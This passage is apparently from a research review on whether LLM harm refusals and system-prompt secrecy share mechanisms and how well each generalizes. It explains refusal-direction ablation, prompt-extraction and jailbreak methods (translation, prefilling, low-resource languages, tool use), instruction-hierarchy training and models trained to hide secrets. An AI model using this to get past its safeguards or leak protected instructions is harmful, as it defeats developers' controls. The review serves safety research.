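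A model with a search tool can also look up the information that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues respond that if the tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This response is only partly convincing, because a model can also explain a difficult paper or combine several, which a novice could not do alone. In a hosted product, though, the developer can control the tools and check the conversation with a safeguard classifier. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in such tools, because a company could let a filtered model search a database of sensitive research only when it serves trusted users.

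The most immediate drawback is the loss of useful knowledge. RMU left college biology nearly intact but greatly reduced scores in virology and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage. The *Deep Ignorance* filter's list of terms includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. In a test that included ordinary web pages, 56% of the documents it flagged were not about the hazardous subjects. A public health researcher would probably notice the gaps in such a model's knowledge.

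More precise filters could reduce this loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful text. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that instead confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights. The developer can then remove that part from the public model and keep a complete version for approved users.

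*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in a single model. Training ties hazardous answers to a special marker that never appears in normal use, and teaches the model to refuse the same questions without it. This may preserve more of the related science. But the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, so a persistent attacker may be able to extract it.

It is unclear how much hazardous knowledge commercial developers have removed from their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the developer filtered out sexual content and personal data and plans to add filters for particular harms later. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text, but none explained exactly what it had removed or how well the filter worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether filtering contributes to the strong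 protection that AISI and FAR.AI measured for biological knowledge, or whether those models contain this knowledge and only refuse to reveal it.

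## Whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism inside the model

A model must refuse requests both for hazardous knowledge it has retained and for secrets in its system prompt. The two refusals often look the same in a transcript, since "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" fits either case. Researchers therefore have to study the model's internal computation to learn whether it produces both refusals in the same way.

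One hypothesis is that a single mechanism produces both kinds of refusal and only the triggers differ. A request for help with a weapon and a request for the garden shop's discount code would then put the model in the same internal state. Suppressing that state should make the model reveal the discount code as well as help with the weapon.

On the other hypothesis, a harm refusal depends on recognizing what a request means, while keeping a secret depends on ranking the instructions in the context. The model has to distinguish the developer, who asked for secrecy, from the user, who is asking for the code. Either ability could then fail without the other. An attacker who disguised the meaning of a harmful request would be no closer to the discount code, and one who passed off a message as the developer's might get the code but no help with a weapon. Nayan and colleagues assume something similar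 when they treat jailbreaking and system prompt extraction as distinct aims and note that success at one does not establish success at the other.

The two kinds of refusal could also share only part of a mechanism, with two separate detectors feeding one common stage that produces the refusal. Evading one detector would then release only one kind of information, while disabling the common stage would release both. The published evidence fits this arrangement at least as well as either simpler hypothesis, though very little of it concerns secrets.

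### How researchers find a refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes an activation for every token. An activation is a list of numbers (3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B), so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Activations for requests the model refuses may lie in a different part of this space from activations for requests it answers.

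To find the direction from one group to the other, researchers record the activation at the end of each prompt, just before the reply begins. They then subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

*d* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Dividing *d* by its length gives *u*, which has the same direction and a length of 1. The researchers then change an activation *h* while the model is running. To remove the direction, they subtract the part of *h* that lies along it:

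*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*.

To add the direction, they use *h*′ = *h* + *αu*, where *α* sets the strength.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives *u* = (0.8, 0.6). A new request with the activation (6, 2) has a component of 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 along *u*. Subtracting 6*u* leaves (1.2, −1.6), which has no component along *u*.

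If removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, the direction helps cause refusals. Researchers usually repeat the test with a random direction of the same size, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can change a model's behavior.

Arditi and colleagues made this method well known in 2024 with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In the chat models they tested, removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it induced refusals of harmless ones. Their harmful and harmless requests came from two unrelated collections, and Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) point out in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* that the resulting direction can also reflect other differences between the collections. They used matched pairs instead, such as two requests for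 a tutorial, worded the same except that one is about picking a lock and the other about planning meals. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, directions from matched pairs changed the refusal rate more than directions from unrelated collections.

Two findings from 2025 complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that independently affect refusal, as well as whole regions of directions that affect it. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness signal is strongest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal at the tokens between the request and the reply. A model's activations can therefore represent a request as harmful even when the model answers it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports this in several languages that are less common in training data. The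 activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models often complied with the harmful ones.

The number of directions that refusal needs is still unsettled, according to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026). The number may also depend on how the developer trained the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions, which weakens attacks that remove a single direction. If two kinds of refusal share a direction, this may be partly because the model learned to begin both with the same words.

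### Refusals for reasons other than harm

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model uses the same mechanism to decline when it can't know the answer as when it shouldn't give the answer.

The researchers wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts on 20 topics. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. One prompt names a target that doesn't exist, and another names a real but sensitive one. The other two are close variants that the model can properly answer. The matching matters because ordinary collections of unanswerable and harmful questions differ in subject and wording.

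The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models refused the first two and answered the other two. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference between the refused prompts and their answerable variants.

| Measurement | Range across the six models |
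|---|---|
| Highest similarity between the two refusal directions | 0.70–0.79 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on safety refusals | 0.82–0.86 |
| The same classifier, tested on knowledge refusals | 0.80–0.86 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 |
| The same classifier, tested on safety refusals | 0.58–0.63 |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles. A value of 0.70 to 0.79 means an angle of about 37 to 46 degrees. The similarity peaked between a quarter and halfway through the layers and stayed high afterwards.

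Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. That figure follows arithmetically from the similarity between the directions, so it adds no evidence. More evidence comes from a separate test with classifiers, which found a strong signal common to both kinds of refusal and a much weaker one that distinguished them.

The classifiers learned to distinguish activations for refused prompts from activations for their answerable variants. A classifier trained on safety refusals worked about as well on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was not far above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing when tested on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. The classifier trained on knowledge refusals may also have used an easier cue. If unfamiliar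 names were enough to identify almost every unanswerable question, it could have succeeded without learning what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

The two kinds of refusal separated sharply in the last layers. Son and colleagues checked which words the final directions made more likely. The shared direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret". In the remaining difference, the safety side favored words about law and privacy, and the knowledge side favored words about what is currently available. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. But the one-sided transfer between classifiers was already present in early layers, so the model distinguishes the two cases in some form long before the last layers.

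Adding either direction to the activations generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, though the effect was much stronger in the retrained Llama than in Gemma. Itai and colleagues found similar cross-effects among refusals based on harm, missing knowledge and ambiguous questions. Refusals unrelated to harm can therefore share much of their mechanism with harm-based refusals, which makes it more plausible that refusals to reveal a secret do too.

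The comparison with secrets is still loose. Son and colleagues' prompts contained no confidentiality instruction, and each was a single message, so the study can't show whether the shared signal weakens over a long conversation. Both kinds of refusal they studied also come from training, while the shop assistant has to learn from its context window that the discount code is secret.

The refusal direction also responds when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They usually need a supportive answer, so a refusal can be a failure. Phi-4-mini refused, deferred or gave a generic reply for between 20.9% and 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection.

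Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless requests, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. The strength of this direction predicted which disclosures a model would refuse. Removing it reduced those refusals but did not reliably make the replies safer, and in several cases made them riskier. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both the refusals and the risk.

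This is good evidence that one direction can serve situations that call for different responses. But a post about suicide mentions death and injury, which could trigger a mechanism trained on harmful requests, while a random code contains much less that could trigger it.

How much less depends on whether the mechanism responds to harm or to alarming vocabulary. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) separated the two in a small test of Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 120 prompts of each kind. The harmless prompts with alarming words included questions like how to kill a Python process. The table shows how often the model refused.

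| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless request | 59% | 8% |

The model refused every harmful request with or without alarming words, so this test couldn't have detected a small effect of vocabulary on those requests. SmolLM2, a small model that refuses less, refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, but 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Refusal in these two models tracked harm more than vocabulary. The 59% may exaggerate the effect of vocabulary, because the two groups of harmless prompts came from different collections.

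If larger models behave similarly, a harm-refusal mechanism would do little to protect the discount code when a customer asks for the shop's instructions in French. It might help when a customer bluntly demands a secret password, because the demand sounds like wrongdoing. This would fit the Nevan audit, where most models revealed the code when given ordinary-looking text tasks, but nobody has tested the explanation.

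### Refusals to disclose the system prompt

The closest published test is *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, in which Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared harm refusals with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as requests for its exact system prompt, safety guidelines or training data. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Joad and colleagues had earlier compared eleven other categories of refusal. The directions for those categories differed, but adding any of them produced refusals about equally well.

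The similarity between Khindkar and Povarova's two directions was 0.25, far below the 0.71 that Son and colleagues measured in the same model for safety and knowledge. The lower figure is weak evidence for either hypothesis. Both directions came from comparisons with the same harmless prompts, which tends to make them similar. If the three groups of prompts were equally far apart, the differences between the harmless group's average and the other two averages would have a similarity of 0.5. Fitting a classifier to only ten prompts of each kind may have had the opposite effect, since even two methods of finding the harm direction from the same prompts agreed only to 0.68.

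The removal experiment is more informative. In layer 20 of 42, Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of separate features, to switch off the 250 features most closely associated with each kind of prompt.

| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harm | 55% | 100% |
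| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Switching off random features changed nothing. So in this layer, each kind of refusal could fail while the other still worked, as the second hypothesis predicts.

However, the refusal rates come from software that looks for typical refusal phrases, and a model can stop using those phrases without revealing anything. A second model judged the replies more closely. Before the intervention, it classed 65% of the replies to questions about the tested model as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which change the subject. With the associated features switched off, 40% were refusals, 50% deflections and 10% neither. The average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by 0.20, which is small enough to be due to chance. Switching off the harm features raised the average score for harmful requests by 0.85.

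The intervention therefore changed how the model declined to talk about itself but hardly affected what it disclosed. The model may also have had nothing to disclose, since the paper does not describe a planted secret. If the context held no secret, the experiment tested the model's trained habit of deflecting questions about itself, which could differ from obeying an instruction to keep something confidential. The same problem affects JustAsk's results on models that may have had no system prompt.

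Results from another layer, layer 31, suggest a shared stage. Switching off the harm features there raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and compliance with questions about the model by 0.65. Many of the features in that layer represent apologies and warnings. Khindkar and Povarova interpret their results as favoring two distinct circuits, and they attribute the overlap in layer 31 to the production of refusal language. But that explanation describes the mixed arrangement, in which separate detection is followed by shared production, so their data seem to fit it better. They examined only three layers, and the uncertainty range for the 0.65 increase is 0.05 to 1.35.

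They also added directions, this time computed from differences between averages. When they added the harm direction to questions about the system prompt, the model kept refusing but gave a different reason. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 when random directions were added. In one reply, for instance, the stated reason changed from the system prompt being confidential to sharing information about it being harmful. Adding the other direction to harmful requests had a much weaker effect.

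Steering also made the model refuse ordinary questions. When the harm features were amplified, it refused 8 of 50 and warned one user that learning Spanish is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor." Amplifying the other features caused 7 refusals, and in most of them the model said that a language model can't have personal experiences. The two sets of features thus produced different styles of refusal, much as the later layers in Son and colleagues' study attached different reasons to a common refusal.

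All of this evidence comes from one family of models, Gemma 2, and the evaluations used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, apart from the test on 50 ordinary questions. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so newer models that resist extraction much better may work differently.

### How a model represents a secret

Several other studies have found internal signals connected with leaks, but they compare leaking with not leaking, or one kind of concealment with another. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a model's activations, taken before it wrote anything, to predict whether it would reveal its system prompt.

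Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, found a way to detect extraction attempts without access to the activations. They append a sentence in which the model says it will give its system prompt, and measure the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small classifier turns these probabilities into a risk score. On eleven open models, a randomly chosen attack of an unfamiliar type scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary query at least 94% of the time. The method also worked when the attack asked for a translation or paraphrase instead of the exact text.

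The researchers then computed a direction from replies that leaked and replies that did not. Steering the model along it raised or lowered both the risk score and how much the model leaked. So there is a direction for leaking the context, much as there is one for refusing harmful requests, but this doesn't show whether the two are related. A model can avoid a leak by refusing, but also by misunderstanding the request or answering a different question.

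A direction for concealment can also work the same way whether or not the hidden content is harmful. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, told two models not to mention their instructions while reasoning, and found that the directions for concealing harmless and harmful instructions were very similar. This fits the idea that concealment depends more on following an order than on recognizing harm, although the study examined the models' reasoning and not their refusals to users.

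A withheld secret also differs from withheld hazardous knowledge in how strongly the model's activations represent it. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) trained classifiers to read a four-digit PIN from the activations of Qwen3-8B as the model began its reply. The classifiers identified the first digit of PINs they had never seen 97.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and their accuracy averaged about 80% across the four positions. They failed when the context contained no PIN, so they were reading the secret rather than some feature of the question.

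The same researchers looked for a direction that controlled the leak, but across many combinations of PIN, layer and strength, the average effect was about zero. In the most extreme results, adding a direction raised the rate at which an observer could identify one PIN from unrelated replies by 80 percentage points, and removing the direction lowered the rate for another PIN by 50 points. Nobody has found a direction that controls this kind of indirect leak as reliably as the refusal direction controls refusal of harmful requests.

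Refusing may not prevent a direct leak. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 adversarial trials in which the model's context contained a protected value. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while declining the request. A stronger refusal mechanism would not have prevented those 27 leaks, which resemble the refusals that printed the code in the Nevan audit.

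### Who is speaking

A model also has to distinguish where instructions came from in order to rank them. Chat software wraps every message in markers that identify its source as the system, the user or the assistant. Developers intend these markers to establish whose instructions count most.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested whether models rely on the markers that show who is speaking. The researchers trained classifiers to read from the activations which role the model assigned to each token. They then ran an ordinary conversation about growing tomatoes in three versions: with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the whole conversation marked as the user's. The roles the model assigned depended more on the style of the writing than on the markers. A user who writes in the style of a more trusted role may therefore gain some of that role's authority.

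This weakness would be especially damaging to secrets. The model protects the discount code only because the developer told it to, so the protection fails if the model mistakes a customer for the developer. The model should refuse to help with a weapon whoever asks, so the same mistake would do less to weaken a harm refusal.

The refusal of harmful requests probably isn't immune to user text that the model mistakes for its own earlier reasoning, since such text could lead the model to continue a harmful answer. One attack could then defeat both kinds of refusal, which may be how a single template in the Gray Swan contest worked on so many different targets.

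Role confusion is a poor explanation for the most successful attacks in the Nevan audit. A request to translate the system prompt into French comes openly from a user, and it can work without the model mistaking it for anything else. The model may instead be confusing instructions, which it should follow, with data, which it should only work on. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* describes prompt injection as a failure of this distinction, in which the model treats user-provided content as trusted instructions. A translation request creates the reverse confusion, in which the model treats the developer's instructions as text to work on.

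### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have computed a direction from refusals to reveal a planted secret and compared it with the harm-refusal direction in the same model. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) came close in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They computed directions from requests for private details about a person that the model was under a standing order not to disclose, but used these directions to compare chat with tool use. Such details can also look sensitive without any order.

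The case for separate detection is therefore indirect. A random code carries no sign of harm, and only the instruction makes it secret. Yet in the audit, Xiaomi's model refused because a list contained the first three characters of such a code. Something other than harm must have triggered that refusal, but the refusal could still have gone through the same later stage as a refusal to help with a weapon.

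An experiment using existing methods could settle much of this. Researchers would plant a random code in an open model's system prompt and request it in identical wording, with and without an order to keep it secret. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions would give a direction for secrecy. They would then remove the harm-refusal direction and count how often the exact code appeared. In a second test, they would remove the secrecy direction and count how often the model answered harmful requests. The first test would count the code itself because Gemma's deflections show how easily refusal phrases can disappear without any disclosure.

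The two refusal mechanisms would share a stage if removing either direction released both kinds of information. They would be largely separate, at least in the layers tested, if each removal released only one kind. Repeating the experiment with a meaningful secret, as the Nevan researchers propose for their audit, would show whether a secret's meaning activates the harm-refusal direction. Repeating it after several turns of pressure from the user would show which signal weakens first.

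## Which kind of training generalizes better

Until someone runs that experiment, the best way to compare the two kinds of refusal is to look at how well each works in unfamiliar situations. Training generalizes if the behavior it teaches persists in languages, formats, conversation lengths and tasks that were missing from the training examples. It has generalized poorly if a model withholds the garden shop's discount code in English but reveals it in a French translation, or declines to discuss a weapon but orders the ingredients when it has a shopping tool.

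Companies rarely publish their training examples, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a test was new to a commercial model. In the most informative studies, researchers trained a model themselves and deliberately left out some kinds of attack.

### What each behavior is taught from

Harmful requests cover a fairly stable set of topics, so a developer can collect thousands of training examples in many phrasings, and nearly all of them call for refusal.

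Developers' secrets can be about anything, and training examples can't include secrets from prompts that haven't been written yet. The model therefore has to learn a general rule of withholding whatever the developer says to withhold.

Developers also differ in how they treat system prompts. When OpenAI researchers introduced hierarchy training in 2024, they taught a model to refuse any explicit request for its system message, whereas Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt. In training data that OpenAI released in 2026, some tasks give the model a password, state that it is not confidential, and penalize the model for withholding it. One sentence in the prompt can therefore change whether the model should reveal a password, but it seldom changes whether the model should help with a weapon.

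This difference could help either behavior generalize better. A model may learn harm refusal more thoroughly because its training examples are consistent, but it may tie refusal too closely to the subjects in those examples. A rule about whose instructions to follow is harder to learn, but it should apply to a secret the model has never seen.

### How hierarchy training began

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models leak prompts and follow injected commands because they give a user's text the same priority as the developer's. To change this, the researchers generated two kinds of training examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

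In the first kind, the developer's and user's instructions agreed. The researchers split a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, between the system message and the user's message. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. This taught it to keep following users when their instructions didn't conflict with the developer's.

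In the second kind, the instructions conflicted. A language model wrote system messages containing rules, such as a ban on legal advice, and then user messages meant to trick a model into breaking them. The target answer was usually the one the model would have given without the offending instruction, or a refusal if no such answer was possible.

Requests for the system prompt followed the same pattern. Wallace and colleagues generated the target answers by telling a model to act as if it couldn't see its system message. In one example, a user asks what the first message of the chat was, and the target answer is that the user's own message was the first. The model trained on these answers learned to deny having instructions as well as to decline to share them. To balance this, the researchers also trained it to answer ordinary questions about the assistant, such as whether it could browse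 the web.

The training data excluded three kinds of attack: attempts to extract passwords or other private details from the system message, jailbreaks, and commands hidden in the output of tools other than a web browser. The trained model resisted all three better than a control model that had the same fine-tuning without the hierarchy examples, with gains of up to 34%. Among the kinds of attack that training covered, the largest gain was 63%, for extraction of the system message. The gain on unfamiliar attacks may be smaller partly because the control model already resisted them better than the familiar ones. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training the model to follow it.

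So training on requests for the whole prompt also helped protect a password inside it. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message. A model that simply ranked system messages above user messages should have been more willing to obey them there. The model may have learned to distrust text that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often than the control did.

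### Training against an attacker that adapts

OpenAI's later work made the training attacks much harder. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the possible replies. Start with every possible reply and go through the roles in order of priority: system, developer, user, tool. If *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies still allowed and *C*ᵢ is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

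*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that leaves at least one reply, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the garden shop example, the developer's instruction forbids any reply that reveals the code FERN20. If a customer asks for answers in French, the model should switch to French, because it can do so without revealing the code. But it should ignore a request for the code itself, since any reply that fulfilled the request would break the developer's instruction.

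Each training task had a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting message, and a short program to grade the reply. Many tasks involved passwords or PINs, and others required a certain word or format. A second model without safety training wrote the conflicting message. It tested a draft on the model in training, received the result, and revised the draft within a fixed budget. The attacks became stronger as the model in training improved.

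Guo and colleagues excluded jailbreaks because a simple program can't reliably judge whether a reply is harmful. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Without those requests, the model's average score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The table shows how often GPT-5 Mini followed the higher-priority instruction before and after this training.

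| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, password in the system message | 99% | 99% |
| Tensor Trust, attack on the system message | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, attack on the developer's message | 76% | 91% |
| Tutor that must withhold a math answer | 96% | 99% |
| Multi-turn conversation, user against system | 84% | 95% |
| Multi-turn conversation, user against developer | 83% | 95% |
| Multi-turn conversation, developer against system | 86% | 86% |

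The multi-turn conversations are better evidence of generalization than the password games, which resemble the training tasks. Each training task allowed only one hostile message, but the model also improved in longer conversations that people had written to attack earlier OpenAI models. It did not improve when the developer tried to override the system message.

The tests are less informative about leaks through hints. The tutor test accepts any reply that gives hints without the final answer. That is sensible for a tutor, but the same rule would also accept the shop assistant's remark about a plant that never flowers. A grading program can search for a PIN or part of one, but that remark would be hard for it to detect as a leak.

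The researchers also paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, with bounties for success, and let them revise their attacks as they went.

| Target | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 7.1% | 0.2% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 46 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against the original model, and 173 against the trained one. These rates cover all 19 types of task, including formatting rules, so secrets alone might be easier or harder to extract. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against the finished model, and it became steadily more successful, which shows that a persistent attacker could still find weaknesses.

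The training made the model a slightly worse assistant. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66% on questions like those users ask ChatGPT.

### What recent system cards measure

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, now list very high scores for following the hierarchy. But in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its tests for injected commands came from the same data as the training examples, so they did not measure generalization to new attacks.

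Later tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from the user and 3.77% of indirect attacks hidden in documents or web pages, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For GPT-6 Astra, the failure rates were 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

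These scores combine every kind of instruction conflict, with no separate figure for secrets. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker. On indirect attacks collected by Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Sol's figure is about three times Astra's, whereas on OpenAI's own indirect tests Sol's failure rate was 18 times Astra's. The number of attempts explains only a small part of the difference between these two ratios.

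The Nevan audit provides some independent evidence on secrets. GPT-5.5 and the later GPT models in the audit kept the code secret from an attacker that OpenAI had not built and that often used languages other than English. These models may have seen similar translation requests in training, which we can't check because OpenAI hasn't published its full training data. Still, the result makes it unlikely that their high hierarchy scores reflect only familiarity with GPT-Red.

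### Models trained to hide a fact

A much narrower kind of secrecy training generalizes badly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained open models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, in order to test methods of uncovering it.

| What the model hid | Main training data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word, about which it gave hints | 300 conversations | Gemma 2 9B |
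| The user's gender | 500 questions with answers | Gemma 2 9B |
| An encoded instruction in its prompt | 43,000 examples | Llama 3.3 70B |

During training, the model also learned to resist attempts to extract the secret. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret from the replies.

The auditor did especially well by supplying the beginning of the model's reply or by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for both the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Random guessing would have gotten the gender right half the time, and the auditor had five guesses at the instruction. The models had apparently learned to keep the secret only when replying normally as an assistant.

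These methods worked much less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. The success rate rose notably when Cywiński and colleagues asked for the word in another language, which suggests that training blocked the word more than its meaning.

This result doesn't show that secrecy is inherently more fragile than harm refusal, because supplying the start of a reply is also a known jailbreak technique. Users of ordinary chat products usually can't supply the start of a reply. The models also had only one short round of fine-tuning, on examples far less varied than those in hierarchy training. Agarwal and colleagues got a similar result in 2024, when refusal training didn't reduce a small model's leaks. Both studies suggest that training on examples of secrecy does little good unless the examples vary enough to teach a general rule.

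### Harm refusal in unfamiliar conditions

Harm refusal can also fail when the language changes. Ifebi and colleagues translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages and tested three small open models from 2024. With Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on average in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French. The success rate was over 70% in languages with less training data, and reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

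Running requests back and forth through machine translation, which changes the wording and sometimes the meaning, also raised Llama's rate in Hindi from 15% to 48%. Translating only the words that made an English request harmful was moderately to highly effective in most of the languages.

These rates probably overstate how much useful help the models gave. The automated judge counted any reply it didn't classify as a refusal as a success, so a model that misunderstood a Yoruba request and wrote something irrelevant could be counted. Yoruba is already written in Latin letters, so converting it to them should change little, but the conversion lowered Qwen's rate from 75% to 0%, which suggests a problem with the text processing.

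Harm refusal and code protection seem to fail across languages for different reasons. Harm refusal mostly held in French and failed in languages the models knew poorly. In the Nevan audit, many models leaked the code in French, which most models know well, or in an English paraphrase, so the task of rewriting the prompt probably contributed more to the leaks than the language did.

Long conversations have also been difficult for harm refusal, and newer models are not always more reliable in them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes attackers that probe the model, adapt to its replies and escalate over several turns. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5. In simulated conversations with users at risk of self-harm, 85.6% of Sol's replies followed the rules, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4. These conversations require the model to respond safely more than to withhold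 information.

GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against adaptive multi-turn attacks. For a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all *n*. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training and describes them as quite different from the ones it had used. In a separate test with fixed prompts, half the prompts came from an attacker kept out of training. Tests with held-out attackers are better evidence of generalization than Astra's 99.99% on the hierarchy tests, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red, the attacker in those tests, to train the model.

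Training models to reason about written rules may have helped. OpenAI's recent models reason before answering, and OpenAI says this helps them follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass them. AISI also credited such training with part of the progress against biological misuse. But neither organization measured the training's effect separately, and GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly to GPT-5.5, so a new generation of reasoning models doesn't automatically do better in long conversations.

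The closest controlled result comes from hierarchy training. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a written safety policy in its system message and tested it on difficult requests about subjects such as crime and harassment. Hierarchy training reduced the rate of unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness. The training contained no jailbreaks, so what the model learned from passwords and formatting rules carried over to harmful requests. But the policy made each harmful request conflict with a higher-priority instruction, so the result doesn't show that hierarchy training would strengthen a refusal that rests only on what the model already knows about harm.

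### The same change applied to both

The most direct comparison is a September 2026 study of tool use, in which Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open models harmful requests in two forms. The model either answered in ordinary text or had software tools that could carry out the request and an instruction to use them.

They then repeated the test with 250 requests to send someone private information about a third person. A fixed system prompt told the model not to disclose such information to unauthorized recipients, so this version tested whether the model followed a confidentiality instruction. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

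| Model | Harmful, in chat | Harmful, with tools | Private, in chat | Private, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 9.6% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 29.5% | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 53.7% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 67.3% | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 45.4% | 67.6% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% | 34.0% | 29.6% |
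| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 78.0% | 56.4% | 48.4% |

Across eight models, refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 39 percentage points, with a range of 15.5 to 84.4. Refusals to disclose private information fell by an average of 51 points, with a range of 4.4 to 99.2, although the 4.4-point drop could be due to chance. Privacy refusals fell more than refusals of harmful requests in five of the models. With tools, seven of the eight refused harmful requests more often than requests for private information.

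Harm refusal generalized somewhat better to tool use, but the results varied more between models than between the two kinds of refusal. Models that lost more harm refusals also tended to lose more privacy refusals (a rank correlation of about 0.93). This suggests a common cause, perhaps the way each developer trained its model to use tools, though eight models from five families are a small sample.

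In the harmful-request experiment, making the tools visible while telling the model to answer in prose produced between 23% and 62% of the final drop in refusals. The models still detected violations but were less likely to refuse them. With tools present, their activations separated forbidden disclosures from harmless messages almost perfectly, scoring above 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

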